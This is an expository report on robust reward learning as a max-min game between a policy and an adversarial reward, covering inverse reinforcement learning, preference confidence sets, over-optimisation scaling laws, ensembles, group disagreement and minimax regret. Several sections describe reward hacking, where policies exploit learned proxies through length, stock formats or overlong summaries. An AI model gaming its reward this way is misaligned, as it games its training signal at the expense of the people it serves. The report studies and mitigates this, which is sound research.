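# Robust reward learning as a game between a policy and a reward function

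## Why learned rewards are treated as a game

Robust reward learning is a branch of machine learning that trains systems whose true reward function is unknown. A reward function scores what the system does, and reinforcement learning adjusts the system's behaviour to raise the score. For many tasks nobody can write down a good reward function, so developers learn one from data, either recordings of an expert or people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. The data usually fit more than one function. Robust methods keep all the functions that remain plausible, called the reward set, and look for a policy, or rule of behaviour, that performs well even under the least favourable function in the set. This makes training a two-player game between the policy and an imaginary adversary who picks the reward. The idea took shape in the 2000s in work on imitating experts, and researchers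 now also apply it to language models.

### Policies, returns and occupancy measures

The usual model of a task is a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the learner takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. A starting distribution over states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 complete the description; a reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ as much as one that arrives at once. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is

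J(π, r) = (1 − γ) · E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the expectation runs over the states and actions that π produces. The factor 1 − γ, which Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, include and many other authors leave out, makes the weights add up to one.

The return depends on the policy only through how often the policy visits each state-action pair. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) records this: it is 1 − γ times the discounted sum, over all steps t, of the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t. The return is then an inner product,

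J(π, r) = Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) = ⟨μ, r⟩.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and a robot spends its first step loading a box and every later step carrying it. Loading has occupancy 0.1 and carrying has occupancy 0.9, so the return is 0.1 r(load) + 0.9 r(carry) for any reward function r.

Much of the later theory depends on this formula being linear in μ and linear in r. It is not linear in π, because changing an early action also changes which states come later. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, present two facts that make it possible to work with μ instead. First, the achievable occupancy measures are exactly the non-negative ones that satisfy a set of linear flow equations (the visits to a state must equal its starting share plus the discounted visits that lead into it), so they form a convex set. Second, each occupancy measure corresponds to exactly one policy, which can be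 recovered by dividing μ(s, a) by the total occupancy of s.

A language model answering a prompt is the one-step case. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the prompt x as the state and the whole response y as the action, after which the episode ends. This setup is called a contextual bandit. The return is the average of r(x, y) over prompts and responses. The occupancy of a pair (x, y) is the probability of the prompt times π(y | x), so the return is linear in the policy itself. An agent that acts over many turns requires the full definition of occupancy.

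### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour of an expert and infers a reward that explains it. In the standard formulation, which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give, the learner has recorded trajectories and a model of the environment, and assumes that the expert acts optimally. If μ_E is the expert's occupancy measure, a reward r explains the expert when no policy does better under it:

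⟨μ_E − μ, r⟩ ≥ 0 for every achievable μ.

Any constant reward c, including zero, passes this test, because every occupancy measure sums to one and every policy therefore earns exactly c. If two rewards pass, so do their sum and all their positive multiples. The solutions therefore form a cone that contains every constant, so no number of demonstrations can narrow them to a single reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called this degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and proposed picking the reward that separates the expert's policy most sharply from the alternatives. This heuristic selects one of the possible rewards but adds no evidence about which is true.

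Constants are the simplest case. More generally, we can choose any function Φ of the state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on the policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) maps out how much freedom of this and other kinds each type of data leaves in the reward. Data from an optimal expert leave a great deal. Almost any function can serve as the value of each state, with rewards set so that the expert's actions just attain that value and all other actions fall short by any chosen margin. A driver who always brakes for pedestrians shows that braking is better than not braking, but not by how much. An expert who makes mistakes in a known pattern, with worse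 mistakes rarer, reveals more, although the terms added from Φ stay hidden. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch) likewise starts from the point that perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

Ambiguity about the reward is often harmless. Skalse and colleagues count it as harmless if every reward compatible with the data leads to an acceptable result in the intended use, and most data sources meet this criterion when the use is computing an optimal policy in the same environment. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Abbeel and Ng, had already shown that a learner may never recover the expert's reward and still perform nearly as well as the expert, as measured by that reward. Ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend on the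 next state, a reward that fits perfectly in the training environment can take any expected value on the state-action pairs whose dynamics differ in deployment. Arora and Doshi point out that two reward functions that agree almost everywhere can produce considerably different behaviour, so the closeness of two reward functions matters less than the return of the resulting policy.

### Rewards fitted to comparisons

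Language models mostly learn from comparisons instead. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns these labels into a reward by assuming that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal rewards give even odds, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. Given n comparisons with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the reward model minimises the negative log-likelihood

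L(r) = −(1/n) Σ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ).

Liu, Shi and Sun describe how developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the whole network on this loss.

The loss depends only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to every reward does not change it, even if the constant is different for each prompt. In the one-step case this is harmless, because every policy gains the same amount. With unlimited comparisons of every pair, the Bradley-Terry model would determine all the differences, because the rate of annotators' errors indicates how far apart two rewards are. A pair that people rank the same way 73 per cent of the time is closer in reward than one they rank the same way 88 per cent of the time. If annotators were perfectly consistent, their comparisons would reveal only the order of the rewards.

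This ambiguity matters in practice because real datasets are finite. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, in which a beat b. The loss has no term for c, so the fitted reward for c can be anything. The starting policy gives the three responses probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, for an expected true reward of 0.675. The paper shows that a standard method may end with a policy that puts half its probability on a and half on c, which fits the data perfectly but has an expected true reward of only 0.5.

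The common defence is a KL penalty. Training maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy, typically the model before this stage of training, and τ > 0 sets the strength. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more weight on responses that the reference policy seldom gives, which tend to be the ones the reward model knows least about. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

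### Over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of how badly a learned reward can mislead. Human labels were too expensive for tracing how the true score changes over the whole course of optimisation, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and recorded both scores, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

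Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that the gold score G followed

- G(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,
- G(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

with constants α and β that depend on the proxy. The first formula had a fair test: the authors chose it from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. A little calculus puts its peak at d = α/(2β). The gain is back to zero at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak, and from there on the policy is worse than the one training began with. Liu, Sun and Zheng use the term reward hacking for that last condition, a true return below the reference policy's. Over-optimisation begins earlier, at the peak.

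Random error in the proxy cannot easily explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise, the expected true reward rises in proportion to the proxy score, with a slope below one. Selecting for a high proxy score would then still increase the true reward, but by less than the proxy score increases. They attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy trained on data where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Optimisation pushes the policy towards responses that the proxy systematically overrates, so the robust approach assumes that the proxy will be wrong about whichever responses the policy comes to favour.

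The KL penalty did not help in their runs. It made the gold score settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping training early would, though they warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. Larger proxies did help. In a comparison of just two policy sizes, the larger policy's gold score peaked at about the same KL divergence as the smaller one's.

These were GPT-3-era models, and the gold model was never a person, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what annotators mark and what they want. The pattern has held up since. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied it in methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and found the same rise and fall. The most useful extension is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling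 laws for reward optimization*, who ask how far one may optimise for a given amount of data. In their model the true rewards of responses are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, the gain over the reference policy is at most

σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The first limit is the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The second is the number of relevant responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The data give the policy no information about the rest, so it can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM draws. The budget should therefore grow only logarithmically with the amount of data.

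Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, peak gold reward followed √log M with an R² of 0.992, against 0.571 for a straight line in M. Plain log M fit almost as well, at 0.990, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth, which is what matters here. Over that 500-fold increase in data, √log M grows by 40 per cent. The experiments used samples chosen or reweighted from a fixed model, without training a policy, and the paper leaves tests with human preferences to future work. Still, if the law is roughly right, collecting more comparisons reduces the problem only slowly, and it makes sense to ask what to do with the uncertainty that remains.

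### Two orders of play

Let R be the reward set. (How to choose it is a problem of its own.) One can write the game in two ways:

max over π, min over r in R, of J(π, r)  and  min over r in R, max over π, of J(π, r).

The outer player moves first. In the max-min problem, the policy is chosen first, and the adversary then picks the reward in R that gives that policy the lowest return. In the min-max problem, the adversary chooses a reward first, and the policy is then optimised for it. The game is zero-sum because the adversary loses whatever return the policy gains. The adversary need not exist. It is introduced to guarantee that if the true reward lies in R, the max-min policy earns at least the max-min value under that reward.

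Moving second is never a disadvantage, and so the max-min value never exceeds the min-max value. For any policy π′ and any reward r′ in R,

min over r of J(π′, r) ≤ J(π′, r′) ≤ max over π of J(π, r′).

The left end does not depend on r′ and the right end does not depend on π′, so we can maximize the left end over π′ and minimize the right end over r′, which proves the claim. The difference between the two values is the duality gap.

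The gap between the max-min and min-max values can be large. Suppose there are two responses and two plausible rewards. The first reward gives 1 to the first response and 0 to the second, and the second reward does the reverse. If the policy is chosen before the adversary picks a reward, the best it can do is choose each response with probability 1/2, which guarantees an expected reward of 1/2. If the policy is chosen afterwards, it can always get 1. The gap closes if the adversary may also pick the average of the two rewards, which gives 1/2 to both responses and so lowers the min-max value to 1/2. General conditions for closing the gap come later in the report. Even when the two values are equal, a policy trained on the worst-case reward may not be robust. In this example, every policy is optimal under the averaged reward, including one that always gives the first response and would get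 0 if the second reward were the true one.

The undetermined constants are also a problem, because an adversary free to subtract a million from every reward would lower every policy's score equally and teach the learner nothing. A common remedy is to score a policy by J(π, r) − J(π_base, r), its advantage over a baseline policy under the same reward, so that constants cancel. Ho and Ermon write apprenticeship learning this way, with the learner seeking a policy that does as well as possible relative to the expert under every reward in a class. Inverse reinforcement learning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning reverses the order of play, choosing the reward first and then the policy. In Ho and Ermon's setting, which adds a bonus for randomness in the policy, these two steps find a saddle point, a policy and a reward from which neither player can gain by changing its choice alone.

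That result suggests why practitioners would like to use min-max. Taken literally, the max-min problem requires a new worst-case reward each time the policy changes, which for a language model could mean refitting a large reward model throughout training. Solving the min-max problem gives a fixed reward, which can then be used for ordinary reinforcement learning with existing software. Finding that reward still requires maximising over policies, and older inverse methods were slow because they did this by solving a reinforcement learning problem in an inner loop. With a KL penalty, the inner problem has an explicit solution, in which π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/τ ). Liu, Lu and colleagues prove that the max-min and min-max orders agree under their assumptions, then use this solution to reduce their game to a single minimisation over rewards.

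The first step is therefore to choose the reward set and the performance measure. The guarantee covers only rewards in that set, and the measure may be the worst return or the worst shortfall from what was achievable. Both choices are needed to tell whether the order of moves matters, and so which algorithms solve the intended problem rather than an easier one. The last step, after training, is to test the policy on rewards that the algorithm did not choose for it.

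## Choosing the set of rewards to guard against

Suppose every reward function with values between −1 and 1 is plausible. One of them gives −1 everywhere, so every policy has a worst-case return of −1, and the max-min problem cannot separate good policies from bad ones. If we subtract a baseline policy's return, the adversary gives −1 to each state-action pair that the policy visits more often than the baseline does, and +1 to each pair that it visits less often. The worst-case advantage is then −Σ |μ(s, a) − μ_base(s, a)|, which is highest when the policy matches the baseline. To improve on the baseline, the learner needs data or assumptions that rule out some rewards.

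| Reward set | Data | Condition for membership | Convex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards that explain an expert | Demonstrations | ⟨μ_E − μ, r⟩ ≥ −ε for every achievable μ | Yes |
| Rewards that fit comparisons | Labelled pairs | r is in a class G and n·L(r) ≤ n·L(r̂) + ζ | Yes, if G is convex |
| Ensemble | The same labelled pairs, several training runs | r is one of r₁, …, r_K | No |
| User groups | Labelled pairs from people who disagree | r is the reward of one group | No |
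| Posterior samples | A written reward and its intended environment | r is one of several draws from the posterior | No |

A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. The finite sets in the table are not convex, but adding all the averages to them leaves each policy's worst case unchanged. This is because return is linear in r, so a policy's return under an average of several rewards cannot be lower than its lowest return under any one of them. Later sections cover Wasserstein balls (all distributions close to an estimated one) and rewards that correlate with a proxy under a base policy, as defined in *Correlated Proxies* (2024).

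For demonstrations, each achievable occupancy measure μ gives one linear inequality on the reward, and the reward set is the intersection of the resulting half-spaces. The slack ε allows the expert to be suboptimal by up to ε. The zero reward satisfies every inequality, so no policy can have a positive worst-case advantage over any baseline. With ε = 0 and the expert as the baseline, the expert's policy has a worst-case advantage of zero, so the robust solution is to imitate the expert. Doing better than the expert requires a further assumption, such as known signs for the weights of the reward's features.

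### Confidence sets from comparisons

When the data are comparisons, some rewards fit better than others. Let L be the Bradley-Terry loss per comparison, n the number of comparisons and r̂ the reward in G with the lowest loss. The confidence set keeps every reward r in G whose total loss nL(r) is at most nL(r̂) + ζ, where ζ is a chosen margin. If G is convex, so is this set, which means that the average of any two rewards in the set is also in it. This holds because −log σ(z) is convex in z, and z, the difference between the rewards r gives the two compared items, is linear in r. Neural networks of a fixed size do not form a convex class, since the average of two such networks is usually not a network of that size.

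If annotators prefer response A to response B in 8 of 10 comparisons, the log-likelihood of the reward difference Δ = r(A) − r(B) is 8 log σ(Δ) + 2 log σ(−Δ). It peaks where σ(Δ) = 0.8, at Δ = ln 4, or about 1.39. The usual 95 per cent likelihood-ratio set contains every Δ whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the peak, which here means every Δ from 0.002 to 3.28. So annotators might favour A between 50 and 96 per cent of the time. If a policy gives A more often than the baseline does, the adversary chooses Δ = 0.002, which makes A count as barely better than B.

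The effect on training is large. With a reference policy that gives each response half the time and a KL penalty of strength τ = 1, the best-fit reward leads to a policy that gives A 80 per cent of the time, while the max-min policy gives A 50.06 per cent. If A had won 80 of 100 comparisons, the set would run from 0.92 to 1.90 and the max-min policy would give A 71 per cent of the time. If A had won only 7 of 10, the set would run from −0.43 to 2.38. Either response could then be the better one, so the max-min policy would be the same as the reference policy.

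*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) works out this kind of pessimism for rewards of the form r(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a), where φ is a known vector of d features and θ is an unknown vector of weights. The method has three steps.

1. Fit θ̂ by maximum likelihood, and compute Σ, the average over the data of (φ₁ − φ₀)(φ₁ − φ₀)ᵀ, where φ₁ and φ₀ are the features of the two responses in a pair. This matrix records which directions in feature space the comparisons tested.
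2. Keep every θ with (θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ − θ̂) ≤ f², where λ > 0 is a small constant. This is an ellipsoid, narrow in well-tested directions and wide in the others.
3. Choose the policy with the best worst case over the ellipsoid.

The last step needs no search for the worst reward, because the minimum of a linear function over an ellipsoid has a formula. If x is the policy's average feature vector minus a fixed reference vector v, the worst case is

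xᵀθ̂ − f · √( xᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x ).

The first term is the best-fit estimate. The second is a penalty that grows when the policy's features point in directions that few comparisons tested.

The radius is f = C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ), where C is a constant, 1 − δ is the confidence level, B bounds the length of θ and 1/γ = 2 + e^b + e^(−b) if rewards lie between −b and b. 1/γ rises from about 5 at b = 1 to about 150 at b = 5, because annotators almost always give the same label when two rewards are far apart, so their labels give little information about the size of the gap. Zhu and colleagues also prove that pessimism can be necessary. In a problem with four actions, the policy that is greedy for the best-fit reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 for every n above 1, while the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

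*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach from linear rewards to general classes of reward functions, such as neural networks. It uses the likelihood set directly, without an ellipsoid. If the true reward belongs to G, the learned policy does nearly as well as any target policy that the data cover, even if the data don't cover other policies. The data cover a target policy if any reward function that agrees with the true one about reward differences in the data must also be approximately right about the target policy.

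That condition is hard to meet for language models. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* that high-dimensional problems rarely satisfy the coverage assumptions behind guarantees on reward parameters. According to Liu, Shi and Sun, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model represents a prompt and response with 4,096 features. Only the bound B limits the adversary in directions that the comparisons don't test.

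### Why the score needs a baseline

Comparisons do not determine the constant C(x) that a reward function adds to every response to prompt x. An adversary could therefore use C(x) to lower every policy's return without limit. Restricting rewards to a fixed range bounds the drop, but the constant can still dominate the score. Subtracting a baseline policy's return under the same reward cancels C(x). Zhan and colleagues subtract a reference term for this reason, as does the later *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

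The vector v serves the same purpose in the linear case. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information only about the second coordinate, since the first is the same for both. With λ = 0.01 and no reference vector, the penalties are 10.05f and 10.00f, so pessimism lowers both scores by nearly the same amount and hardly affects the choice between them. With v = (1, 0), the penalties are 0.995f and 0, so the full uncertainty about the difference affects the choice.

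The choice of baseline can change which policy is best in a max-min problem, though it makes no difference when the reward is known. In the case where A won 7 of 10 comparisons, if the baseline always gives A, so does the max-min policy, and the same holds for B. Zhan and colleagues recommend a baseline taken from the data. If the baseline is one of the policies the learner can choose, the max-min policy's worst-case advantage over it is at least zero, because the baseline's advantage over itself is zero. The trained policy is then no worse than the baseline as long as the true reward is in the set, but this guarantee is useful only if the baseline is acceptable.

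### Replacing the boundary with a penalty

Finding the worst reward inside a confidence set is hard when the reward is a neural network. Zhan and colleagues suggest dropping the boundary and adding the fitting loss to the adversary's objective:

max over π, min over r, of J(π, r) − J(π_base, r) + β · n·L(r).

The adversary may now choose any reward in G, but it incurs a penalty, weighted by β, for fitting the comparisons badly. A larger β keeps the chosen reward closer to the best fit, as a smaller margin ζ does. The two players can alternate gradient steps. The policy raises its reward, while the reward model lowers scores on the policy's behaviour, raises them on the baseline's and keeps fitting the labels.

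For any one policy in a convex problem, some β gives the same worst-case reward as a given ζ. But the matching β differs between policies, so a fixed penalty defines a slightly different game from the hard set. In the example with 8 wins out of 10 and a baseline that gives each response half the time, β = 1/6 moves the worst-case Δ to 0 against a policy that always gives A, but only to 0.62 against a policy that gives A 75 per cent of the time. With the hard set, the worst-case Δ would be 0.002 against both policies. The fixed penalty therefore gives a milder worst case for small departures from the baseline.

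The theory also covers the penalised form. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, analyse an algorithm that includes the reward-fitting loss as a penalty from the start. For tasks of H steps, they prove that the shortfall is of order H²√(C/n), where C is the largest ratio of the best policy's visits to the data's visits at any step. The result holds for trajectories with numerical scores and, up to constants from the preference model, for comparisons.

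### Ensembles as reward sets

Training K reward models on the same comparisons takes less compute and gives the adversary a set of only K rewards to choose from. In practice, most methods take the lowest score separately for each response, which is more pessimistic than choosing one reward model for the whole policy. In the earlier example of two responses and two opposite rewards, an even mixture earns 1/2 under either reward, but the lowest score for each response is 0, so the policy gets no training signal.

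Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues with ensembles of five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the proxies' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In one condition they flipped 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. For best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, while the mean over-optimised on noisy labels. Final gold scores were up to about 30 per cent higher than with a single proxy on clean labels and 75 per cent higher on noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation, but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty, with coefficient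 0.01. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which greatly reduced performance.

In that experiment a gold model, not people, labelled the proxies' training data, and the members of each ensemble all started from the same pretrained network. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preference data for two of its three tasks and also varied the pretraining. Five T5 language models were pretrained from scratch at each of three sizes, and each was fine-tuned five times. The 25 reward models at each size had almost the same accuracy on held-out data, but two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Ensembles that varied the pretraining seed generalised better than those that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and both beat single models.

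Before combining scores, Eisenstein and colleagues had to deal with the constant C(x). Suppose one model scores two responses 5 and 4 while another scores them 0 and −1. The difference is the same, but the minimum always comes from the second model, so the first has no effect. The researchers added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls all models towards a common zero. Even with this penalty, the minimum did worse than the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation.

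Ensembles did not stop every kind of reward hacking. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for quality wrote too much, and assistants overused stock answer formats. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so the set of rewards the policy was trained against did not include the true reward. If each model's score is the true reward plus a shared error b(x, y) plus an error of its own, the mean, the minimum and the mean with a variance penalty all contain b in full. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for large ensembles, in which the trained policy converges to the one for the true reward if the members are unbiased, and to the one for the biased average if they share a bias.

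*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) connects the three rules. An adversary replaces the distribution of scores r for a response with a worse one, subject to a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the two. The resulting score is −β log E[ exp(−r/β) ], which approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks to zero. If the scores are Gaussian, it equals the mean minus variance/(2β).

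The Gaussian shortcut can be inaccurate when one model's score is far from the others. If four models score a response 1 and the fifth scores it −1, then at β = 0.2 the exact score is −0.68, but the shortcut gives −1.4, which is lower than all five models' scores. Hahami and colleagues point out that the variance estimated from five models has a relative error of about 71 per cent. They still recommend the shortcut as a default for small ensembles, because estimates of the finer shape of the distribution are even less accurate.

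Developers have an incentive to use reward models that share more parameters, because this saves memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) identifies the memory and computation that full ensembles need as a drawback. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one shared network with a separate linear output for each ensemble member and takes the minimum of their outputs. The results on pretraining seeds suggest that such members will also share more of their mistakes.

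### Groups that disagree

A finite reward set can also describe people who want different things. A single reward model fitted to a mixed population learns the average preference, and *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) studies how this affects minority groups. Suppose 80 per cent of annotators prefer A to B nine times in ten, and the other 20 per cent prefer B nine times in ten. Overall, A wins 74 per cent of comparisons, and the fitted reward is 1.05 higher for A than for B, as if everyone mildly preferred A. The paper proves a lower bound on how much a group loses under a policy trained on this single reward, compared with a policy trained for that group alone. The bound is larger when the group's preferences are more distinctive and when the group is a smaller share of the population. In an experiment with film reviews, most simulated users wanted positive text and a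 minority wanted concise text. The policy trained on a single reward produced positive text and ignored length.

Their remedy uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between assigning annotators to groups and refitting one reward for each group. It then trains the policy to maximise the KL-penalised return of the worst-off group. In the example of A and B, with an even baseline, the resulting policy mixes the two evenly.

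The formula is the same as for an ensemble, where at most one reward is right and more data should narrow the set. Here each reward is right for somebody, so more data only describes the disagreement more accurately. The case for max-min is then moral, and Chakraborty and colleagues take it from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which judges an outcome by how the worst-off person fares. Max-min also requires comparing rewards between groups, which pairwise labels do not fully support. A baseline removes each group's arbitrary constant, but the scale still depends on how consistently a group answers, so a group whose members label carelessly appears to have less at stake.

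A group's reward is harder to estimate when the group is small. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that as the minority's share of the data falls, MaxMin-RLHF estimates the minority's reward less accurately and so produces responses that score worse for that minority. The paper's method learns features common to all groups, so data from the majority can improve the minority's reward model.

### Written rewards as evidence

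Sometimes the only data is a reward function that somebody wrote. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as evidence about what the designer wanted in the environment the designer had in mind. They assume that a designer with true weights w chooses written weights w̃ with probability proportional to exp(β wᵀφ̃), where φ̃ is the average feature count of the behaviour that w̃ produces in that environment and β is the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives

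P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the reward functions that the designer might have written.

The test case is a robot whose designer thought about grass, dirt and a target, but not lava. Since the training map contains no lava, the feature count for lava is zero whatever reward the designer writes. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w), so if the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior. The robot draws samples from the posterior and plans for the worst of them. On test maps with 5 per cent lava, it went around the lava, while a robot that took the written reward literally often drove through it. The method worked less well when the reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

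The planner did better when it chose the worst sample separately for each step than when it chose one for the whole trajectory. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest this is because a single sample rarely contains the worst case for every type of terrain. They also note that a robot planning this way avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a pot of gold, along with bad ones.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) uses the posterior without an adversary. It combines several written rewards, each designed for its own environment, and maximises the expected reward. This is the same as planning with the average reward, so it ignores how uncertain that average is.

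### How large the set should be

If the set is too small, it may exclude the true reward, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. If it is too large, the policy stays at the baseline. For comparisons, a statistical starting point is the 95 per cent margin, which is 1.92 for one unknown difference and about 9.2 for ten. In the theorem of Zhan and colleagues, ζ grows with the logarithm of the effective number of reward functions in G. For linear rewards this logarithm is roughly d log n, so the margin per comparison, ζ/n, shrinks as data accumulate. The theorem leaves a constant in ζ unspecified, so in practice someone has to tune it. With an ensemble or posterior samples, the number of members determines the size of the set, since the minimum of more draws tends to be lower.

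New data can also be collected where the set is widest. Zhu and colleagues propose comparing pairs of responses whose feature differences the existing data cover least. *OPRIDE* (2026) uses its confidence set to find two promising policies whose relative value is most uncertain, then collects a comparison between their trajectories.

These margins allow only for sampling error. Suppose A wins 8,000 of 10,000 comparisons, mostly because it is longer and annotators in a hurry favour length. The 95 per cent set for Δ runs from 1.34 to 1.44. If careful readers would find the two responses equally good, the true difference of 0 lies far outside the set, and collecting more labels of the same kind only makes the set narrower. Guarding against this kind of error requires either a wider set than sampling error alone requires or evidence that does not share the annotators' bias.

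## Choosing between worst-case value and worst-case regret

Once the learner has a reward set R, it still needs a way to score policies against that set. Researchers use three main yardsticks:

- worst-case return (or worst-case value): min over r in R of J(π, r)
- worst-case advantage: min over r in R of [ J(π, r) − J(π_base, r) ]
- worst-case regret: max over r in R of [ max over π′ of J(π′, r) − J(π, r) ]

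The learner maximises worst-case return and worst-case advantage, and minimises worst-case regret. If the true reward is in R, the policy's return is at least its worst-case return, and its improvement on a baseline, such as the expert in apprenticeship learning, is at least its worst-case advantage. Worst-case regret is an upper bound on how much better anyone could have done by knowing the true reward in advance. A minimax-regret policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret.

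These criteria can lead to very different policies. Suppose a delivery robot can take a known road, worth 1 under both plausible rewards, or a shortcut, worth 0.9 under one reward and 10 under the other. Maximising worst-case return selects the known road, which avoids a possible loss of 0.1 but gives up a possible gain of 9. Maximising worst-case advantage keeps whichever route is the baseline, since neither route beats the other under both rewards. The minimax-regret policy takes the shortcut about 99 per cent of the time, and its worst-case regret is just under 0.1.

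Regret also removes the arbitrary constant that comparisons leave in each reward, because the best policy's return contains the same constant. It doesn't remove differences in scale, so if one plausible reward is ten times another, its regrets are ten times as large and tend to determine which policy is chosen.

### Why regret is harder to compute

The worst-case regret of an occupancy measure μ is the maximum of ⟨μ′ − μ, r⟩ over rewards r and achievable alternatives μ′. For a fixed r and μ′ this is linear in μ, so the learner's minimization problem is convex. The adversary's maximization problem is harder because its objective multiplies two unknowns, r and μ′.

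Minimax regret is easy to compute for a short list of K reward functions when the environment is known and the policy may be random. We compute the best return V_k for each reward function r_k, then solve one linear programme over the policy's occupancy measure μ, minimising δ subject to V_k − ⟨μ, r_k⟩ ≤ δ for every k. The computation becomes harder when the set of reward functions is a continuous region. The worst reward function then lies at a corner of the region, and separate upper and lower bounds on 50 reward values give 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵.

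*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012, first presented in 2009) avoids listing the corners by alternating between two problems. A linear programme finds the best policy against the rewards found so far, and a second programme finds the reward under which that policy has the most regret and adds it to the list. The process stops when the second programme finds no reward that gives the policy more regret than those already on the list. The second programme needs a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair to describe the adversary's own best policy, so the computation grows quickly with the size of the task. Dropping the yes-or-no requirement made it much faster, and the error in minimax regret averaged well under 10 per cent.

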